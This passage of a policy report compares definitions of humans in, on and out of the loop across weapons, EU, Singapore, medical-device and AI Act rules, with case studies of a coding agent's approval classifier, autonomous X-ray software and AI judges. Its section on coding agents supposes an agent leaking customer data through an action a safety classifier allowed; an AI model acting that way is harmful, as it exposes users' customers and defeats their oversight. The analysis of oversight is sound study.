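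A larger change may be coming. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision curtailed operators' ability to exercise human judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the published rule. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial capability by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous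 Warfare Command*.

### The words move into civilian policy

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Under these guidelines, a human is in the loop if they can intervene in every one of the system's decision cycles, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human is on the loop if they can intervene "during the design cycle" and monitor the system's operation.

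This is a big change from 2012, when the on-the-loop operator of a weapon watched it act and could stop it. Under the expert group's definition, the human on the loop may intervene only before the system goes live and then just monitor it.

The group added a "human in command", who oversees the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The group defined no position for a human out of the loop. EU legislators later used none of these phrases in Article 14 of the AI Act, which sets out the oversight duty.

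The definitions in the 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework are closer to the weapons definitions. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. With a human "over the loop", which the framework treats as another name for on the loop, a person supervises and can take control if something unexpected happens. With a human out of the loop, the AI has full control "without the option of human override".

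To choose between the positions, a company using the framework estimates how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how probable it is. An online shop's product recommendations score low on both, so the human can stay out of the loop. A medical diagnosis calls for a human in the loop. Parasuraman and colleagues multiplied severity by probability, but Singapore's framework keeps them as separate axes of a grid. When a harm is severe but very unlikely, the company has to use its own judgment.

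AI agents fit this grid badly, because one agent can take a hundred steps with very different stakes. On 22 January 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced a separate framework for agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Companies are to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", in the words of FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. A person can therefore be in the loop for a payment but not for the forty searches that led to it. The regulator also warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to Fintech News Singapore, the regulator is concerned about users who over-trust systems that have been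 reliable in the past.

Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, use a fourth set of definitions. They define a human in the loop as anyone involved in an individual decision made together with an algorithm. This includes many people whom others would place on the loop.

| Definition | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | A person commands each use of force | An operator watches and can override | The weapon acts without human input |
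| EU expert group, 2019 | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | People can intervene during design, and they monitor operation | Not defined |
| Singapore, 2020 | Nothing happens until a person acts | A person supervises and can take over | No person can override |
| Crootof and colleagues, 2023 | A person is involved in the particular decision, or can intervene in it | Largely merged with "in the loop" | Nobody reviews, evaluates or oversees |

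Crootof and colleagues give the example of an AI that evaluates people. A company's software scans job applicants' résumés and recorded video answers, then rejects those who don't meet its criteria. Suppose recruiters wrote the criteria and a manager checks the rejection statistics every month, but no one sees a rejection before the applicant does, and no one can reverse it.

Under the EU group's definition, this software has a human on the loop, because people could intervene in its design and they monitor its operation. The human is out of the loop under Singapore's definition, and also under the weapons definitions if "rejecting an applicant" replaces "delivering force". If applicants could ask for a person to review a rejection before it takes effect, Crootof and colleagues would arguably count this as a human in the loop, even in a month when no applicant asks.

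The company could honestly advertise "human-on-the-loop oversight" in all of these cases, and an applicant who read the advertisement would probably imagine someone watching.

### Which loop, and what the person is there for

Better definitions would fix only part of this problem, because whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the loop begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with an elevator, which works the same way however its task is described. If the task is to move the car in response to a request, no human is in the loop, since elevator operators have disappeared. If the task includes deciding when to call the elevator and which floor to go to, the passenger makes most of the decisions and the machine carries them out.

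The choice of loop has legal consequences. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon to focus on selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build and use systems that recommend targets, even though a recommendation can get someone killed. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reports from documents seen by Bloomberg that a US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 opens the way for more use of AI in designating targets, so this gap has probably become more important.

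The EU's data protection law has a similar gap. It restricts "solely automated" decisions that have significant effects, so the human involvement that matters is at the last step. If software scores a thousand applicants and a recruiter picks from the top twenty, a person makes the final choice but never reviews the other 980 applicants.

A wider definition of the loop could avoid such gaps, but it would cover every system. Crootof and colleagues point out that people design every system, choose its data, ask it questions and put its conclusions into effect. If all these people count as in the loop, the phrase no longer separates an essay grader that a teacher checks from one that nobody checks. Crootof and colleagues accept that a narrow definition is sometimes useful, but they object that regulators adopt one without noticing.

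They also argue that lawmakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely explain what that person is supposed to do, and that without an explanation, no one can tell whether the person helps. They list nine possible roles.

The most obvious role for a human in the loop is to correct the system when it has a fact wrong, has missed something unusual about a case, or is biased. Michigan used software called MIDAS to find unemployment fraud, charge people with it, and begin taking their wages and tax refunds, all with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The difference suggests that reviewers caught many errors, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. Even so, human review was a poor safeguard, since almost half of the findings that passed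 it were wrong.

A person can instead provide resilience by standing ready to take over or shut the system down when it breaks. She can give reasons for a decision, which makes it easier to accept or contest. She can protect the dignity of the people a decision affects, on the view that having a machine alone decide something important about one's life is degrading. She can also take responsibility for the outcome.

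The remaining roles have less to do with the quality of decisions. A person may slow a system down on purpose, as when a website makes visitors identify pictures before they can buy tickets. She may also link the system to its users, or be there to preserve her job or as a sign that something has been done about the risk.

Each role needs different working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs time and evidence, and she can work out of sight. Someone who gives reasons has to understand how the system reached its result, or she will only be making up an explanation afterwards. Crootof and colleagues think a person can fairly bear responsibility only if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for something she couldn't have prevented. The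 roles can also conflict. For example, a reviewer whose job is to slow the process down will seem to be failing if her manager measures cases per hour.

"A human in the loop" is therefore an incomplete description unless it includes which decision the person takes part in and what she is there to do.

### Case B: who approves the agent's actions

In case B, someone or something has to allow each action a coding agent takes. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has gone through three arrangements for doing this in a short time.

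At first the agent asked the user before acting, unless she had changed the settings. She read the proposed command and approved or refused it, so she was in the loop, at level 5 of the 1978 scale.

Many users then chose to approve everything automatically. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reports that new users did this in roughly 20% of their sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, the study also found that users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between two user messages), while experienced users did so in around 9%.

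People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. A user who approves each action has little need to interrupt, since she can refuse. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is the only way to stop it. The figures fit a move from in the loop to on the loop.

These figures don't show that individual users changed their habits, because people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the tool before their 750th session. They also don't show how many of the uninterrupted turns anyone was watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to sit through. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and some of those users surely left their desks. A user who leaves goes from being on the loop to being out of it, even though no setting has changed.

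In August 2026 the classifier became the default approver on several plans. The February figures predate this change, so we can't use them to judge whether people still watch when they know something else is checking.

The user's position now depends on which decision one asks about:

| Decision | User approves each action | User approves everything automatically | Classifier approves |
|---|---|---|---|
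| Should this action go ahead? | In the loop | On the loop while she watches, otherwise out | The same, but back in the loop after repeated blocks |
| Should the finished code go into the product? | In, if she reviews it | In, if she reviews it | In, if she reviews it |
| Should the agent work this way at all? | In, if she considered the settings | In, because she changed the setting | In, if she considered the default |

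The middle row shows why many programmers are comfortable letting the agent run. They no longer approve each edit, but they are still in the loop for the result, so if the agent writes a bad function, they can find it when they read the code and throw it away. This doesn't work for deleting a database or publishing a report on a public website, because it is too late to refuse once the action is done. A person has to be in the loop for the action itself in such cases, which are roughly the ones the classifier looks for.

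The bottom row corresponds to the EU group's "human in command". The agent used to ask for approval by default, but now a user has to turn approvals back on herself. If she has never opened the settings, it is a stretch to say that she decided how much control to give away, because Anthropic made that choice for her.

A user can also reserve some decisions for herself. If she writes an "ask" rule for a folder, she is in the loop for that folder, whatever the classifier would have decided. The rule works much like one of Singapore's checkpoints.

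The original arrangement gave humans less than full control. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who approves commands for that long will probably approve many without reading them. Crootof and colleagues would still count such a person as in the loop, because they deliberately include people who only rubber-stamp decisions. Other scholars would not, and Crootof and Kaminski had set a stricter standard in earlier work.

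A careful classifier could well be better than a tired user at correcting errors, but it can't take over her responsibility. If the agent leaks a customer's data through an action the classifier allowed, the customer will complain to the user or her employer, though neither of them saw the action. The user had the power to stop it, at least in theory, but she lacked the information and, if the upload took two seconds, the time.

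## 2014 to 2026: Risk categories for medical software

Levels of automation and human-in-the-loop schemes both describe how a person and a machine share a decision. Medical regulators started instead by asking how much a patient's health depends on the machine's output. In their scheme, a doctor's approval of each output affects the risk category only if it changes what the output is for.

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12 after its document number, covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. It applies to a program that reads scans on an ordinary computer, but not to the program inside a pacemaker.

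### Two factors and four categories

The first factor is how significant the software's information is to a healthcare decision. Software is used to "treat or diagnose" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon, which includes screening for a disease. Software "drives clinical management" if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis or by sorting patients by urgency (triage). Software "informs clinical management" if it lists options or gathers information without triggering near-term action.

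The second factor is the state of the patient's condition. A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. A serious condition progresses moderately, is often curable, and does not normally need urgent treatment. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management | Example |
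|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II | Telling two kinds of stroke apart on a scan to choose emergency treatment (IV) |
| Serious | III | II | I | Analysing heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat (II) |
| Non-serious | II | I | I | Analysing eye images to guide the next test for astigmatism (I) |

The nine cells follow a simple formula, although IMDRF doesn't write it out. Let $r$ be 3 for treating or diagnosing, 2 for driving and 1 for informing, and let $s$ be 3, 2 or 1 for a critical, serious or non-serious condition. Then

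$$\text{category} = \max(1,\; r + s - 2)$$

Making the software's role one step less decisive therefore lowers the category as much as using it for a condition one step less serious, except at the bottom of the scale. Unlike Parasuraman and colleagues' measure of risk, the formula does not include how often the software is wrong, so two programs with the same purpose get the same category even if one is much more accurate.

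Two of IMDRF's examples concern skin lesions that may be cancerous. Software that analyses a lesion's structure and identifies it as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what a clinician already knows, is in category III. The disease is the same in both, but the second program's output only aids diagnosis.

Adding the factors can also put very different products in the same category. Category III includes both a program that plans radiation treatment for tumours and one that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus. The first only aids treatment, but for a critical condition, while the second directly treats a condition that IMDRF counts as serious.

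Software meant for several conditions gets the category of the most serious one. The category also rises when lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, because the condition then counts as critical.

### What the category leaves out

IMDRF lists more than a dozen factors that can make software more or less dangerous to patients, including how heavily users rely on the output, whether they can detect an error, and how transparent the inputs and methods are. Only some of these can be identified from a manufacturer's description of the intended use, so IMDRF based its categories on the two factors that such a description can contain. Manufacturers are still left to consider transparency, but it doesn't affect the category.

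The definitions of the conditions indirectly account for the user's ability to notice an error. A serious condition normally leaves time before treatment, which IMDRF says gives the user "an ability to detect erroneous recommendations". A fast-moving critical condition may not leave that time. The definitions therefore treat time as a safeguard, although IMDRF warns in the same document that users can get used to software over the years and stop questioning its output.

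IMDRF states that its categories are not a regulatory classification. National regulators decide under their own laws which tests a product must pass and whether anyone may sell it.

### Where case D falls

Case D is the ChestLink software, which signs off normal chest X-rays and sends the others to radiologists. IMDRF has no chest X-ray example, but its definitions point to category IV. The doctor who ordered the X-ray can act immediately on a report that it is normal, so the output counts as diagnosis. The condition is critical because the gravest intended condition determines the category, and the X-ray might have shown a collapsed lung or a tumour. Prioritising the remaining X-rays is triage, which alone would give category III.

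If Oxipit sold the same software as an aid for radiologists who read and sign every report, as British rules require, the software would drive clinical management. That would lower its category by one step, to III.

Software can be in category IV without acting alone. The stroke software in the table is in that category, although a doctor may well look at the scan and choose the treatment herself. N12's categories therefore don't show whether a human is in the loop.

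### Degrees of autonomy

IMDRF added a description of the human's role in IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81. It also covers software inside physical devices, which N12 left out. Among many features that manufacturers should consider describing, it distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | What happens to the output | Where the user is |
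|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | The user considers it when making a decision | In the loop |
| Supervised | It affects care without approval, but the user supervises and can intervene | On the loop |
| Conditionally autonomous | Some outputs affect care without a user, and others go to a clinician | Out of the loop for some outputs, in it for others |
| Autonomous | It affects care without the user's intervention | Out of the loop |

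The last column gives the equivalent human-in-the-loop term for each degree. The two middle degrees are hard to rank, even though IMDRF calls autonomy a spectrum. Under supervised operation, someone could stop any output, but nobody approves them. A clinician under conditional autonomy reviews some cases carefully and never sees the rest. Which of the two leaves more judgment to the software probably depends on which cases the clinician doesn't see.

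IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that "independently filters normal findings" and has a clinician review the abnormal ones, which is what ChestLink does. The most dangerous mistake in such a design is to call an abnormal image normal, because that image never reaches a radiologist, whereas a normal image called abnormal takes a radiologist some time to review.

A longer example in the same document shows how this happens even when a clinician appears to be in the loop. The software searches health records for signs of prediabetes and presents patients above a threshold to a clinician, who decides what to do about each of them. The clinician isn't told about patients below the threshold, so perhaps nobody makes a decision about them. IMDRF considers the overall risk fairly low, since prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to notice it. A patient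 whose chest X-ray is wrongly cleared may have fewer such chances, because a signed "normal" report discourages people from looking again.

Another feature is when in a patient's care the software is used. Triage comes early, outlining an organ on a scan comes midway, and recommending a dose comes late. A late output leaves fewer steps at which someone could catch an error, but an error in an early one can lead to the wrong care. Manufacturers should also consider whether the user has time to review the basis for the output.

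IMDRF describes three levels of explainability. Users can follow and evaluate a decision tree that shows how each input led to the result. They can partly evaluate an image on which the software has highlighted the areas that influenced the result. They can't evaluate a "black box" whose logic is unexplained or too complex for them to understand. Under N12, transparency did not affect the category, but manufacturers using N81 consider it as part of the risk.

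IMDRF concludes that a trained user doesn't by itself indicate fewer hazards or more. It compares two versions of software that shows trends in data from heart-failure patients' wearable monitors. In one version only the patient sees the trends, and in the other a healthcare provider sees them too. The provider can interpret the data better and respond to them, which may reduce some hazards, but the software now has to present the same information clearly to two very different groups of users.

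IMDRF also suggests that manufacturers can set the probability of software failure to 1, because there is no broad agreement on how to calculate it. They then estimate how likely the failure is to lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. For an AI evaluator, this would mean assuming that it returns a wrong verdict and asking who would notice before the verdict did damage. Developers often ask only how frequently the evaluator agrees with human raters.

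N81 doesn't replace N12. EFPIA (2024), the European pharmaceutical industry association, commented that some people had read the draft as a replacement, and it suggested a sentence to rule this out. The final version includes one. It also avoids assigning "a single 'correct' and universal category" to any product, so it doesn't specify whether, or by how many steps, greater autonomy should raise a product's N12 category.

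IMDRF says that manufacturers should determine the risk category before they add controls to reduce the risk. A doctor's review of every output can count as part of the product's normal use, which makes the software non-autonomous from the start, or as a control that the manufacturer adds because the software makes mistakes. The doctor does the same work in both cases, but her review may lower the category in the first and shouldn't in the second.

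### Human oversight in the 2026 draft

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93, 7 April 2026) has a section on oversight, which IMDRF calls essential throughout the life of an AI-enabled device. Designers should consider whether users can interpret the output, override or reverse a recommendation, and interrupt the automation. Clinicians can also help choose the model's inputs and label its data, and people should watch for declining performance after release.

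Including all of these activities makes "human oversight" almost as broad as it was in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines. The oversight section doesn't specify any output that a person must approve, and it doesn't tie the amount of oversight to a risk category or degree of autonomy.

The IMDRF draft is more specific about how oversight can fail, listing automation bias, fatigue from verifying outputs, too many alerts, and loss of clinical knowledge through long reliance on the software. It also lists the opposite problem, users who dismiss correct outputs. Such problems may develop over time and escape notice in testing or early use. If so, a study in which doctors catch the software's errors in their first month of use is weak evidence that they will still catch them in their third year.

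### The American test: can a clinician review the basis?

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has to decide which decision-support software counts as a device at all. Congress exempted some of it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

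1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

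The fourth criterion comes closest to a rule about AI judges. Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in what the user can check. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The program for cancer treatments is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient. The program for depression treatments does neither, so it is a device.

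Software can still be a device even when the doctor has enough time to consider its suggestions. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the report rather than the images. The doctor has plenty of time, but the software is a device because she can't see which facts from the patient's record it used, whether the developers kept the test data separate from the training data, or which variables influenced the result.

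Software that uses machine learning can still qualify for the exemption. The developer should describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and the output should show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. Even with all this, a doctor may be unable to trace how a complex model reached its answer, but she would have much more information for evaluating it than a teacher who sees only the score an AI judge gave an essay.

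FDA justifies the fourth criterion partly by citing automation bias, which increases under time pressure. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion, however clearly it presents the basis for its recommendations. For example, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart problems can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is regulated as a device.

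The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, thought some of its conditions went beyond the law. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA softened its position on software that gives only one recommendation but kept its overall approach. The FDA still considers that such software fails the third criterion, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

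This change affects the level of automation because a doctor chooses from a ranked list but can only accept or reject a single recommendation. That difference resembles the boundary at which Onnasch and colleagues found worse performance after a breakdown. The FDA limits the risk by excluding urgent decisions and requiring that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require evidence that they do so. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so its legal status doesn't change if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the basis.

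The guidance refers readers to N12 for risk categories, but the two documents serve different purposes. Transparency can determine whether software is a device in America, but it has no influence on the software's IMDRF category. The FDA also loosened its relation to IMDRF in one respect on 6 January 2026, when it withdrew its guidance adopting IMDRF's principles for the clinical evaluation of software, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports. The decision-support guidance still links to IMDRF's version.

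### Rule 11 in Europe

The EU turned the idea behind N12 into law. Rule 11 of its medical device regulation assigns software to one of four classes, from I to III with class II split in two:

- Software whose information people use to make diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa.
- It moves up to class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention.
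- It moves up to class III if such a decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Monitoring software is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

According to the European Commission's 2019 guidance, Rule 11 was meant to mirror IMDRF's framework, but it does so only loosely. IMDRF separately considers how much the software's output influences a decision, while the text of Rule 11 mostly considers how much harm the decision could cause. IMDRF puts software that predicts asthma attacks from lung-function readings and symptom diaries in category I, but Rule 11 puts the same software in at least class IIa if a doctor uses its output to adjust treatment. This matters because manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves but need an outside body to certify the higher classes.

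The guidance includes a table that matches IMDRF's categories to possible EU classes but leaves out class I. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revision of the guidance in June 2025. Sobande (2025), who works for a regulatory consultancy, found that the revision made useful clarifications, including the first mention of the term "medical device AI", but no substantive changes.

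Rule 11 doesn't mention autonomy. If the possible harm is the same, software is in the same class whether a doctor weighs its output carefully or acts on it automatically. Rule 22 comes closer, putting therapeutic devices in class III if their built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of automated defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and can deliver a shock. European law thus has a special risk rule for machines that diagnose and then treat, but no equivalent for machines that diagnose and then sign a report.

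### Machines that already judge patients

Some medical software already makes judgments that used to need a specialist. The three best-known examples differ in how much of the judgment they take over and in the evidence supporting them. All three analyse images, so none could qualify for the American exemption.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first software allowed to make a screening decision alone. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers them to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months, without a clinician having to interpret the photographs first.

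The evidence was a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018 as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American sites. Specialist photographers also took more extensive images, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded as the reference. The system detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease, against a preset goal of 85%, and cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a goal of 82.5%. It returned a result for 96.1% of participants whose eyes could be graded.

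The system therefore missed about one in eight people who had the disease. A specialist examines the patients it refers and can catch false alarms, but the people it misses may wait a year for another screening. The FDA accepted this risk for a narrow use, in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

The trial's reference came from expert graders and better images, so the trial measured more than agreement with ordinary doctors. In that respect, it is better evidence than most evaluations of AI judges. An essay's grade has no such reference, and the human marks used to test an AI judge may be no more reliable than the judge. But the trial measured accuracy at one visit, and didn't test whether patients screened this way kept more of their sight.

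ChestLink's permission is harder to assess because the full clinical file that a manufacturer submits for a class IIb European certificate isn't normally public. ChestLink received its certificate in 2022. Class IIb seems low for software that IMDRF's definitions would put in category IV, since a missed tumour can kill. The Commission's guidance may explain the gap, because it bases the class on the harm that is "reasonably likely" if the information is wrong, and ChestLink clears an X-ray only when its confidence is very high.

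After the certificate was issued, Plesner and colleagues independently tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72%. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it could have correctly taken over about 8% of all the X-rays in these hospitals.

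The same figures look less reassuring to a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared. It would have cleared 130 images, ten of them abnormal, making about one in thirteen of its "normal" reports wrong. The researchers classed a finding as critical in only one of the ten. Almost three quarters of the patients studied had abnormal X-rays, and the proportion of wrong reports should be much smaller where most people are healthy. To judge how safe such software is, a hospital needs the error rate among the X-rays it clears, which nobody will read, and can't infer that rate from the 99.1% alone.

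MASAI, the largest of the three trials, shifted less of the judgment to software. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which AI software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas.

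The software set how much human attention each woman got but never cleared anyone by itself. This approach reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers (338 against 262), with a similar rate of false alarms (1.5% against 1.4%).

Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI arrangement therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share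 of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other.

The MASAI software already had a European certificate as a reading aid, so its makers could sell it without the trial. The trial's results give screening programmes a reason to use one reader instead of two for most women. They don't support removing the remaining reader, and they don't show how much of the effect came from sorting the mammograms and how much came from showing radiologists the scores and marks.

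Among these three products, greater autonomy did not come with stronger evidence. The product in MASAI was tested in a randomised trial with follow-up, and at least one radiologist read every woman's scans. IDx-DR made screening decisions alone after a prospective test of its accuracy. ChestLink issues reports that no radiologist reads, and no randomised trial of it had been published when it was certified.

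## 2019 to 2025: The EU's human oversight requirement and tests of human reviewers

Rule 11 classifies medical software by the harm a wrong decision could cause, regardless of who supervises the software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds a requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. In 2019, the Commission's expert group had already listed "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The 2026 amendments postponed the Article 14 duty but did not change its wording.

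### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires designers to build systems that people can oversee effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This is stricter than the 2019 guidelines, under which a human on the loop might be able to intervene only during design. A ministry that tested an exam grader for two years and then left it running unattended couldn't rely on the testing to meet this requirement.

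Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is there to catch the errors that remain, which are probably rare and unusual.

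Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or both. Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the law treats autonomy as a matter of degree, but it contains no scale of its own. Two providers of the same exam grader could reach different conclusions about what is proportionate, and the article wouldn't determine which is right.

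The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column applies them to case C, the model that grades exams:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a teacher |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows which kinds of answer it marks badly, and she can see if its average grade drops overnight |
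| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she is inclined to agree with a grade because it is on her screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "62" is a mark or a percentile |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can change 62 to 70, or ignore it and mark the script herself |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt a grading run without corrupting the grades already recorded |

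The provider must deliver a system that lets her do all this, "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph doesn't require her to approve each grade. The word "reverse" implies that some outputs have already taken effect, so a human on the loop can satisfy Article 14. She only has to remain aware of automation bias, and a person can be well aware of it and still follow a wrong grade.

The fifth paragraph is the only one that always requires a human in the loop. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas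 could easily lead to someone being detained.

The word "separately" matters because the second check catches fewer errors if the first one influences it. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second verifier sees the first one's confirmation and tends to go along with it, the rate could stay close to one in five. According to the explanatory note on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page, both verifiers can come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks, but such a record is hardly evidence that the verifiers reached their conclusions independently.

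### Who may be the overseer

Article 14 is mostly about the product, and Article 26 about the organisation using it, called the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose people to oversee the system, make sure they are competent, trained and authorised, and give them "the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. If a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people. The article sets no minimum time per case, so a school could argue that a teacher with 400 grades to check in an afternoon has the necessary support, and a court would have to decide.

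In legal language, a natural person is a human being, while a legal person can be a company or a university. An AI model is neither, so a deployer can't appoint an AI evaluator as the overseer, however accurate it is.

A second model can still help the overseer. Recital 73 asks for mechanisms that guide and inform the person about whether, when and how to intervene, and a model that picks out doubtful grades could be one. Suppose an AI grader returns 2,000 exam grades and the second model forwards 60 of them to a teacher. If she can also open the other 1,940 and change any of them, the school can reasonably say that she can override the output "in any particular situation", as Article 14 requires. If her screen shows only the 60, that claim looks weak, because she can change only the grades the second model selected.

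Even with full access, the reviewer learns about the grader's mistakes mainly from another model. Automation bias may therefore affect both which grades she examines and how she judges them.

### Who scores the tests of the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that developers build many products on. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to test them adversarially, which means trying to make them misbehave. The article doesn't specify who or what may score the results. The explanatory note on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds only that providers can use internal or independent external testing, as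 appropriate.

The more detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations.

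The Code's evaluation rules don't reserve scoring for people either, so evaluation teams and outside evaluators could use an AI judge for it. The rules call for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. For the full assessment before release, they require a qualified evaluation team, and give a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as examples of suitable qualifications. They also describe 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. An outside evaluator must be a natural or legal person with no financial or managerial dependence on the provider.

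Providers would have to disclose this, though, because their report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, must describe how the evaluations were scored. The report must also cover any use of the model in overseeing or evaluating other models, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials could rescore the samples, but if an AI judge mis-scored 5% of transcripts, the chance that five random ones contained no mistake would be $0.95^5$, or about 77%. The AI Office can request a larger sample.

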